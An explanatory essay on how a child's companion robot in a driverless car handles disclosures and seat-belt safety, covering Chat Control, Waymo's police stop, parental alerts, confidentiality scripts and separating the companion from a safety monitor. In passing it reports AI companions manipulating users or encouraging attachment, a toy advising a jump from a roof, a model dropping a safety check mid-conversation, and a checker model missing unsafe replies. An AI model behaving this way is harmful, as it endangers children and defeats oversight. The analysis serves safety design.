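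A mandated reporter uses judgment before passing on a child's alarming words. A teacher, for example, has training, sees the child every day, and notices bruises or a change in mood. She knows whether the child makes up stories. She is also accountable for her decision, so she has reason to think before she reports. A robot that sent every suspicious sentence to the authorities would be reporting without this judgment.

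It is probably best for the robot to flag worrying remarks and for a trained person to decide whether to report them, using the same standard of reasonable suspicion as a teacher. This also has a drawback, because strangers at a company would read some of what a child said in confidence, and most of what they read would turn out to be harmless.

### The companion as informant

Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, are worried about a law that would push companies towards watching. "Chat Control" is the critics' name for a proposed European Union regulation against child sexual abuse online. Their argument runs as follows:

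1. The proposal applies to services through which people communicate with each other, and it borrows a broad definition of them from telecommunications law.
2. Some robots could meet that definition. One example is AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom for a child who can't attend and lets the child take part from home.
3. Providers must assess the risk that abusers will use their service, including whatever risk remains after they have taken precautions.
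4. That risk never reaches zero, so a provider always has a reason to monitor more.
5. A robot has cameras and microphones in private rooms. Monitoring it would cover gestures and feelings as well as messages, and the companion would become an informant.

They add that any channel built for monitoring gives attackers a way in. This risk is serious for a child's robot, because an attacker could listen in through an alert system that can send audio out of a bedroom.

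The second step is weaker for Mia. The definition covers communication between people, so it might apply when her robot connects a call to her mother, but it doesn't easily fit her chat with the robot itself. Akalin and Giaretta suggest that storing a user's words online could bring a robot under the proposal's separate rules for hosting services, though this depends on treating a conversation as a request to store it. They acknowledge that neither the proposal nor its explanatory memorandum mentions robots, and they present their paper as a warning rather than a prediction.

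The law is also aimed at abuse images and at adults who approach children for sex, and it wouldn't settle what a robot should do about Uncle Rob. The part of the argument that carries over best is the technical point that software can't find the one worrying sentence without examining all the others, which is true of Mia's robot under any law. But a robot that checks speech on the device and sends nothing unless it finds a likely danger passes on much less of what a child says than one that uploads the whole ride.

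An informant also serves the purposes of the person it reports to. A robot that calls for help because Mia has swallowed a battery is acting for her, even though she asked it not to call. The objection becomes strong when the robot reports things that matter to the listener but don't help the child, such as the mug or the purple car.

### Chat Control in early December 2026

The EU has not yet agreed on the permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. In December 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its version.

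A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 lets companies choose to scan messages until April 3, 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). It doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages that aren't encrypted this way.

The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary message scanning permanent. The European Parliament wants monitoring only of specific users and with a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But a document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning.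 The German Bar Association fears that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encryption, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

The negotiators are due to finish on December 8, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force.

### The police stop in San Mateo

On July 6, 2026, Waymo reported two 15-year-olds riding in one of its driverless cars to the police in San Mateo, California. Its staff had seen them on the car's camera. Although the riders hadn't disclosed anything, the company still had to decide whether to report them, whom to tell, what to say, and whether to let them know.

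Waymo's operations team phoned 911 at about 2 p.m. The police told Neuman that the call was about people who might be intoxicated shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle. Waymo remotely stopped the car in a parking lot. According to *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026), at least five officers with weapons raised and a police dog then approached. The guns were toys that fire soft, water-filled beads. Nobody was hurt, and the police released the teenagers to their parents. When the news was first reported, prosecutors had not yet decided on charges.

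Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that, according to a police spokesperson, Waymo "used a ruse" by telling the teenagers the car was having trouble, so that officers could get into position. The police stress that the doors were unlocked. The account of the ruse comes from the police, since Waymo didn't answer Ding's questions for *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026) about how it had learned of the behavior or whether it had told the teenagers it was pulling the car over.

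Waymo had good reason to call the police. A gun fired from a car window endangers people on the street, and a toy can look real on camera. The ruse is also defensible, because telling armed riders that the police are coming could get someone shot. But it kept two children with toy guns in a car while armed officers approached, and nobody warned them to put the toys down. If someone had asked over the speaker what they were firing, the answer might have changed the call.

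It isn't clear that Waymo could have phoned a parent first, because it offered no parent-linked teen accounts in California.

The wording of the report matters for a robot as well. "Firearm" is a conclusion, and it led to what the police call a high-risk stop. If the report had been "Two young riders are firing something that looks like a gun", the police would have known about both the danger and the uncertainty. If Mia's robot has to report what she said, it should pass on her exact words, her age and what is still unclear, rather than "child reports abuse".

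The experts Neuman interviewed disagreed about whether such monitoring is acceptable. Security researcher Bruce Schneier compared it to a taxi driver looking in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, noted that carriers may already have legal duties to report or protect, but worried that companies would use those duties as a pretext for collecting data indiscriminately. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, said that being in a car with no other person "makes you think it's private." A companion robot on the dashboard would probably strengthen that impression in a seven-year-old.

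### Alerts to parents

Chatbot companies have mostly chosen to alert parents rather than the police. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent and a teenager aged 13 or older link their accounts. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and, if it seems serious, contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The parent receives the information they need to help, but not the conversation. OpenAI also said it might contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

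In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and that it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. Bondu, a talking toy, can also flag statements about self-harm for a parent.

In 2025, Character.AI sent parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had talked about. This protects ordinary secrets well, but parents wouldn't have learned about a crisis from it.

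ChatGPT's arrangement resembles the best division described above, in which software flags concerns and people decide how to respond. An alert gives the parent a reason to start a conversation without sharing a transcript. But it is no use, and may be dangerous, if the linked parent is the cause of the teenager's distress.

### Why most alerts would be false

Real dangers are rare in everyday conversation, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose, for example, that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a real danger, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would produce about 21 false alerts for every correct one.

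In 100,000 conversations, 100 contain a real danger, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. About 1 in 22 of the 2,093 alerts is therefore real. A family whose child talks to the robot once a day would get about seven false alerts a year.

The table compares this detector with two ways of improving it. One is to make it stricter, so that it catches 70 percent of real dangers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The other is to have a trained person review every alert from the original detector, assuming the reviewer forwards 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones.

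| System | Real dangers reported, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Stricter detector | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Original detector with a human reviewer | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The stricter detector gets rid of most false alerts but misses 30 children in danger. With the reviewer, the system misses about 14 and sends the same number of false alerts, but the reviewer has to read 1,998 harmless conversations.

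Human reporters also raise many alarms that nobody confirms. According to *Child Maltreatment 2022*, US child protection agencies investigated or otherwise responded to the cases of about 3.1 million children and found about 559,000 of them, or 18 percent, to be victims. The agencies had already screened out many reports, and an unconfirmed case wasn't necessarily a false alarm. Still, 18 percent is four times the original detector's 4.5 percent.

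Whether a 4.5 percent chance is high enough for the robot to act depends on the action. In the seat belt example, a spoken check was worthwhile at 0.2 percent, while a call to Mia's mother needed 12.5 percent. Abuse does more harm than a few minutes without a belt, but a false accusation against an uncle also does more harm than a needless phone call, so the robot's maker would have to work out new thresholds. An unreviewed alert is clearly enough reason for the robot to ask Mia an open question, but a poor reason to send police officers to her house.

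### What the robot can promise

A robot should never promise a child complete secrecy, because its maker can't keep that promise. Parents and the authorities can both ask for a young child's data. According to Neuman, Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information across all its services, including Waymo, in the first half of 2025, and disclosed some information in response to more than 80 percent of them. A maker that deletes recordings quickly can promise more secrecy, but it may also delete evidence that a child needs.

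Another reason the robot shouldn't say "It's our secret" is that adults who abuse children often use the phrase, and a friendly robot shouldn't get a child used to hearing it.

A robot that promises to keep a child's secrets, but is honest about the exceptions, may lose less trust than designers fear. In a 1997 experiment, Ford, Millstein and colleagues played 562 Californian high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality, either unconditionally or with the usual exceptions for danger. The rest heard no mention of it. About 47 percent of those who heard either promise were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. However, 72 percent of those who heard the unconditional promise would return to that doctor, compared with 62 percent of those who heard the conditional one. These were teenagers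 imagining a visit to a doctor, so the result is only a rough guide to children and robots.

Younger children need simpler promises. Levinson and colleagues left out the five- and six-year-olds in their workshops because these children couldn't engage meaningfully with questions about what a robot may share. No study appears to have tested the following scripts, and the age limits are a matter of judgment.

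| Age | What the robot can say, if it is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | "If you're hurt or scared, I get a grown-up." | Any offer to keep a secret |
| 7 to 9 | "I don't tell on you for little things. If someone could get hurt, I get a grown-up, and I'll tell you first if I can." | Details of who stores what |
| 10 to 12 | The same, and "The company keeps what you say for a week, and your parents can ask to see it." | Any claim that only the robot is listening |
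| 13 and over | "Your parents don't see our chats. If you might be in serious danger, a person checks and may contact them or someone else who can help." | Any suggestion that it decides alone |

The robot should explain when it will tell an adult what a child said. It should do this when the family first sets it up, with a parent listening, and again whenever it matters, because a child of Mia's age won't remember an explanation from three months ago. If she asks, "Can you keep a secret?", the robot has to answer before she tells it: "I can keep a surprise. If it's about someone getting hurt, I'd have to get help. Do you still want to tell me?" She may decide not to, and the robot might then miss something serious. It can reduce that risk by adding that she could also tell her teacher or her gran.

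## One system or two: separating the companion from the monitor

So far, the same robot has told Mia her story, judged whether she might be unbelted and decided when to call her mother. A maker could instead use role separation, which means giving the companion and monitoring roles to different systems and defining what each may send the other. For example, the companion could be a language model in the dashboard robot, and the monitor could be a small program in the car that reads the buckle sensor and a cabin camera.

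In a combined design, one system is both companion and monitor. In an unlinked design, the companion and monitor are separate systems that exchange no information. A raise-only design also uses two systems, but the companion can start a check by reporting a concern to the monitor, such as something the child has admitted. The companion can't cancel a check, even if the child says nothing is wrong.

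Some families will get an unlinked design without choosing it. A toy company's robot probably has no connection to the car's buckle sensor, so the car may chime about the belt while the robot keeps telling the story.

### Mia's ride under each design

Suppose the buckle opens for ten seconds and latches again just before Mia mentions Teddy. The monitor uses its camera only during a check, to protect her privacy.

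| What happens | Combined | Unlinked | Raise-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia says "Yeah, I did it," and the sensor reads "latched" | One model has both facts and may give her word too much weight | The companion accepts her answer, and the monitor reads the sensor | The companion thanks her, and her answer has no effect on the monitor |
| The buckle opens for ten seconds, then latches | The model gets the signal in the middle of a story and may ignore it | The monitor chimes until the belt latches | The monitor chimes and records the gap |
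| "Teddy's got the belt now" | The model may connect this with the gap, or play along | The companion can't pass the remark on, and the sensor reads "latched" | The companion forwards her exact words, and the monitor starts a check |
| "Only joking!" | The model may drop the check | There is no check to drop | The companion forwards this too, but the check continues |
| Mia shows her belt, or doesn't | The model judges whether to resume the story | Nobody has asked to see it | The monitor looks, then ends the check or moves to a stronger response |

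The unlinked design fails when Mia mentions Teddy, because the companion that picks up her words can't alert the monitor, which has the camera. A stricter monitor could use the camera whenever the buckle had opened and closed, and would catch this case without relying on what Mia said. It would still miss a child who wriggled out from under a latched strap and told only her robot.

The invented figures from the seat belt example allow a rough comparison. On 100 unbelted rides, 70 children say they are buckled and 30 admit they aren't. Suppose the companion recognizes 80 percent of the admissions, and the combined system accepts a child's "yes" over an "unlatched" reading one time in five. The table shows how many of these rides each design would catch, excluding any extra camera checks.

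| How unbelted children leave the buckle | Combined | Unlinked | Raise-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latched on 5 rides, open on 95 | 83 | 95 | 96 |
| Latched on 50 rides, open on 50 | 55 | 50 | 62 |

The raise-only design catches at least as many unbelted rides as the unlinked one, because it has the same monitor and one more source of clues. But it also makes about 14 needless requests to see the belt in every 900 belted rides, when a properly belted child says she isn't buckled.

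The separate design outperforms the combined one only because of the one-in-five assumption. A combined system that never let a "yes" overrule the sensor would catch just as many rides. The case for separation therefore depends on whether a maker can guarantee that rule inside a single model. A language model usually follows a written instruction not to cancel checks, but it may stop following it during a long, playful conversation. A separate companion can't cancel a check however the conversation goes, because the monitor doesn't accept that command.

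### What safety engineers require

Engineers try not to let a safety function depend on anything less reliable than itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009) applies this principle to digital equipment in nuclear power plants. Under this guidance, a safety channel should work without any information or resources from outside its own division. Outside signals must not be able to block or delay it, and ordinary control stations can't suppress a safety function. The channel should accept outside messages only if they support the safety function.

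A raise-only link fits these rules, since a report about Teddy supports the belt check and "Only joking!" can't suppress it. But under the same rules, the maker can't treat the companion's hearing as the main protection. The monitor must work even if the robot is switched off, mishears Mia or plays along with her.

The combined design does poorly under the same rules. The NRC cites an engineering standard that classes equipment with both safety and other functions as part of the safety system. For Mia's robot, the whole storyteller would have to meet the same standard as the belt check. Under the guidance, makers should also test every possible combination of inputs to the device that ranks conflicting commands. A maker could nearly do this for a buckle sensor and a few fixed messages, but not for a model that can take in and produce almost any speech.

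Under the guidance, commands that put equipment into a safe state take priority over all others, but some equipment has no single safe state. A valve, for example, may have to be open in one emergency and closed in another. The danger of stopping a car likewise depends on the road, so the belt monitor should signal the driving system to find a safe place to stop rather than apply the brakes itself.

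The main vehicle standard, ISO 26262, contains a similar principle, though a family car doesn't need a nuclear plant's safeguards. The standard grades a car's components by how rigorously engineers must develop them, and its ninth part, *Road vehicles* (2018), covers when components with different grades may coexist. In the wording quoted by exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, interference means that a failure in an ungraded or lower-graded component spreads to a higher-graded one and violates a safety requirement. For example, a story program might freeze the belt monitor by filling the memory they share.

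The standard defines freedom from interference as the absence of such spreading failures, as Haworth (2017) quotes in *A question about ISO26262*. So a maker may run both jobs on one computer if it can show that the storytelling can't disable the safety check. Showing this requires analyzing all the subparts of a design, which takes a lot of resources, according to Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*.

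ISO 26262, a vehicle safety standard, covers malfunctions but not how well a system performs when it works as designed. A companion robot that takes "Teddy's got the belt now" for a joke hasn't malfunctioned, so its maker could meet the standard and still have a robot that misreads the remark. Another vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

The standard for personal care robots may not apply to Mia's ride. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), known as ISO 13482, excludes the car because it travels faster than 20 kilometers per hour, and may exclude the robot if it counts as a toy. The standard's replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, covers service robots and was awaiting formal approval in mid-2026. The 2024 draft has clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and interlocks that control when a robot can start.

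### The Braunschweig draft

*Compensating the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (Schräder, Stolte and colleagues, 2021) describes how an absent adult's tasks in a driverless vehicle could be divided among three levels, according to how far ahead each level has to plan. The paper comes from the Braunschweig group behind autoELF, the prototype family car.

The strategic level plans the whole trip. If the original destination would put a passenger at risk, it can turn the vehicle back, choose another destination, stop immediately, or alert a control room or rescue service. The tactical level handles the current situation, including how to maneuver, where to pull in and when to unlock the doors. The operational level turns those decisions into commands for the brakes, steering, doors and other equipment.

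The tactical level also reports problems to the strategic level. If traffic prevents the doors from opening at the destination, for example, the strategic level has to change the plan. If a passenger had a medical emergency, the strategic level would decide whether to keep driving and where to go, while the tactical level adjusted the car's driving on the way. On Mia's ride, the tactical level could leave a longer gap to the vehicle in front, and the strategic level could decide whether to go home or call her mother.

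The car would need to observe its passengers as well as the road. Schräder and colleagues list what cameras and microphones can detect without touching anyone: speech, identity, gestures, posture, body temperature, heart rate, breathing and falls. The car could combine these with a stored profile of each family member. Seat belts aren't on their list, though posture could help show whether a child is still in her seat.

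The draft suggests that a social robot could communicate with passengers at all three levels, but adding one would require more modules. Mia would then talk to the car through her robot, and the car would make the safety decisions. The draft allows for limits on who may override the car, at which level and under what conditions, but it doesn't say whether a robot could cancel a check.

Schräder and colleagues did not test any of this on passengers, and they call their work a draft and the outline "still abstract". The draft describes a functional architecture, which shows what tasks a system performs and how they connect, regardless of the parts it uses. Two boxes in the diagram could run on one computer and fail together, so the draft supports separating the decisions but does not settle whether to build one system or two.

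### Gemini in Waymo's cars

Waymo already carries passengers in vans with a separated design. On August 19, 2026, it opened its purpose-built Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. The vans include Google's Gemini assistant, which riders open by pressing an icon on the screen. They can ask it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or explain a monument.

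Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, Gemini has no access to real-time driving data and stays inactive until a rider engages it. A rider can ask it to request a pullover, but it can't otherwise control the car's movement or route. Waymo still describes it as a beta.

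The pullover request resembles a raise-only link. Waymo calls it a request, which suggests that the driving system still chooses where and when to stop. But neither company describes Gemini as a safety monitor. Waymo's cameras can do some of that work. Its *Fully autonomous FAQs* says the company may use them to help in an emergency or check that riders are following the rules.

A remark about Teddy could therefore fail to reach the staff who can use the cameras. Gemini wouldn't hear the child while it was off, and although it might hear her while it was on, Waymo's description doesn't mention it alerting those staff. Keeping the assistant off until someone presses a button protects riders' privacy, but it also means that nobody is listening if a child admits something unprompted.

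An earlier version of the assistant's instructions shows how Waymo thought about the boundary. Wong disclosed them on December 24, 2025, eight months before the launch, according to Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in car assistant* (2025). The released assistant can request a pullover, which the earlier one couldn't, and its instructions may differ in other ways.

An identity rule in the instructions forbids Gemini from taking credit for driving or for seeing the road. If a rider asks how it sees, it must answer that the Waymo Driver uses sensors. The rule keeps Gemini's answers honest about which system does what, and it discourages riders from giving driving orders to a system that can't carry them out.

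If a nervous rider says "That seems close," Gemini's script is to acknowledge the feeling and then make a short, confident statement about how safely the car is designed. The approved reply is that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and keeps a safe distance. Gemini also must not comment on what the car is doing at that moment, and it would give the same reply even if the rider were right that something was too close.

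Under its instructions, the assistant's highest priority is rider safety, privacy and "providing a feeling of security". Safety and the feeling of security usually go together, but a child happily riding without a seat belt feels secure while being unsafe.

In an emergency, the assistant was supposed to direct riders to the Support button on the screen or tell them to call 911. For an urgent stop, it would point them to the pullover button, which took three taps, including one to confirm. The assistant also had a function for calling rider support, but using it isn't part of the emergency rule that Wong quotes. An adult can probably manage the buttons, but a frightened seven-year-old might not find them, or might unbuckle to reach the screen.

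The passages Wong quotes from the instructions don't mention seat belts or children, so a company adapting the instructions for a child's ride would have to write those parts itself.

### A second model that checks the first

A maker could also leave the belt check in the companion and add a second model to check the companion's replies. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker like this called SHIELD, a language model instructed to read an exchange and either let it pass or issue a warning. It looks for replies that encourage excessive attachment, cross personal boundaries, act out abuse or violence, manipulate the user into talking longer, or discourage human relationships.

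The researchers used language models to create 100 test messages, 18 for each of the five problems and 10 ordinary technical questions. Five models answered them, producing 498 usable conversations. One researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged every conversation and found 64 inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate ones.

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced inappropriate behavior by 50 to 79 percent, depending on the model, and preserved 95 percent of appropriate exchanges. The reduction is the share of inappropriate conversations that SHIELD flagged. The highest figure comes from 11 of 14 conversations and the lowest from 8 of 16, so the range is weak evidence of which companion is easiest to supervise. Overall, SHIELD missed 26 of the 64 inappropriate conversations, or about 4 in 10.

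The results also depended on the checker's instructions and the model it ran on. When the checker had its most detailed instructions, 5.2 percent of all conversations were inappropriate and unflagged, compared with 9 percent when it had the shortest. When it ran on Llama Guard 4, a model built to classify unsafe content, it flagged nothing. A maker therefore can't assume that a safety model will recognize the particular problem it needs to catch.

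SHIELD ran on Llama Scout, which was also one of the five companions. SHIELD flagged 6 of that model's 10 inappropriate replies, about the same share as it flagged overall. Ten replies is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model used as a monitor can catch mistakes it made as a companion.

The test's biggest gap for a child's robot is that every conversation had only one round. The Miko 3 reached its advice about jumping from a roof through several cheerful exchanges, and this test can't show whether SHIELD would have detected that gradual shift. The messages were also synthetic and in English, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

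SHIELD checks what the companion says, not whether the child is safe. A maker could give it new instructions to flag any reply that ignores a possible hazard, but it would still rely on the companion's conversation. If the speech recognizer transcribes "I'm not buckled" as "I'm buckled," SHIELD gets the same wrong sentence. A buckle sensor or camera gives the monitor evidence that doesn't pass through the recognizer.

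Checking also takes time. A robot that speaks has to wait for the check to finish before each reply, or risk saying something inappropriate and then having to correct it. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that people may turn off or reject a checker that noticeably slows the conversation.

### A child hears one friend

Even if engineers separate the companion from the monitor, Mia hears one friendly voice. If she tells the robot about Teddy and the car then asks to see her belt, she may feel that her friend told on her. She may also assume that the whole car knows anything the robot has heard. An identity rule like Gemini's might help an adult, but no study appears to have tested whether a seven-year-old would understand it.

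The companion can't cancel the belt check, so the check works whatever the child believes about the robot. But separating the two systems does little to protect her trust, so the robot still has to warn her before the ride, perhaps by saying, "The car checks your belt. If I think you could get hurt, I tell the car."

Giving the monitor its own voice could help a child tell it apart from the companion. It would also let the monitor speak if the companion robot stopped working. But the two voices can disagree, and a child who is used to playing one parent off against the other may try the same with machines by saying, "The robot said I could stand up." The family needs to decide in advance which voice the child should follow. In its rider rules, Waymo similarly tells people to follow the screen or support staff in an emergency. In Mia's car, the monitor should decide about seat belts, and the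 companion should support its decisions.

Separation can also make the companion's reassurance less reliable. Suppose the car brakes hard and Mia asks, "Am I safe?" A companion that has no safety data and is instructed to be reassuring may say yes even though the belt is around the bear. Mia can't tell that the answer is a guess, so she may stop worrying about the belt, which she could have fixed.

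This is a good argument against cutting the companion off completely, but a raise-only design doesn't require that. The monitor can send the companion a few fixed messages, such as "belt seen in place", "belt not confirmed" and "check in progress". The NRC allows two-way communication between safety equipment and ordinary equipment as long as it can't harm the safety function. The companion must not be able to change the monitor's answer.

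If no message arrives, the robot should admit that it doesn't know. The leaked Gemini instructions forbid inventing an answer when data is missing, but they allow a confident general statement when a rider is nervous. A child's robot should follow the stricter rule even when it is comforting the child. It can say, "That was a big stop. I'm here. Let's look at your belt," which comforts her without claiming that she is safe.

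A language model could still turn "belt not confirmed" into "you're all set". The monitor should therefore supply anything the robot says about the belt, and the robot should repeat it word for word before returning to its own words.

Two systems also cost more than one. Ben-Zion and colleagues expect many companion companies to resist safeguards like SHIELD because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A carmaker could build the monitor instead, since it already supplies the buckle sensor and doesn't profit from keeping the child engaged. Robot makers and carmakers would need a shared message format, and each system would need to log what it sent and received. Without those logs, if Mia were hurt, the robot's maker could insist that it had passed on her remark about Teddy while the carmaker insisted that the remark never arrived.
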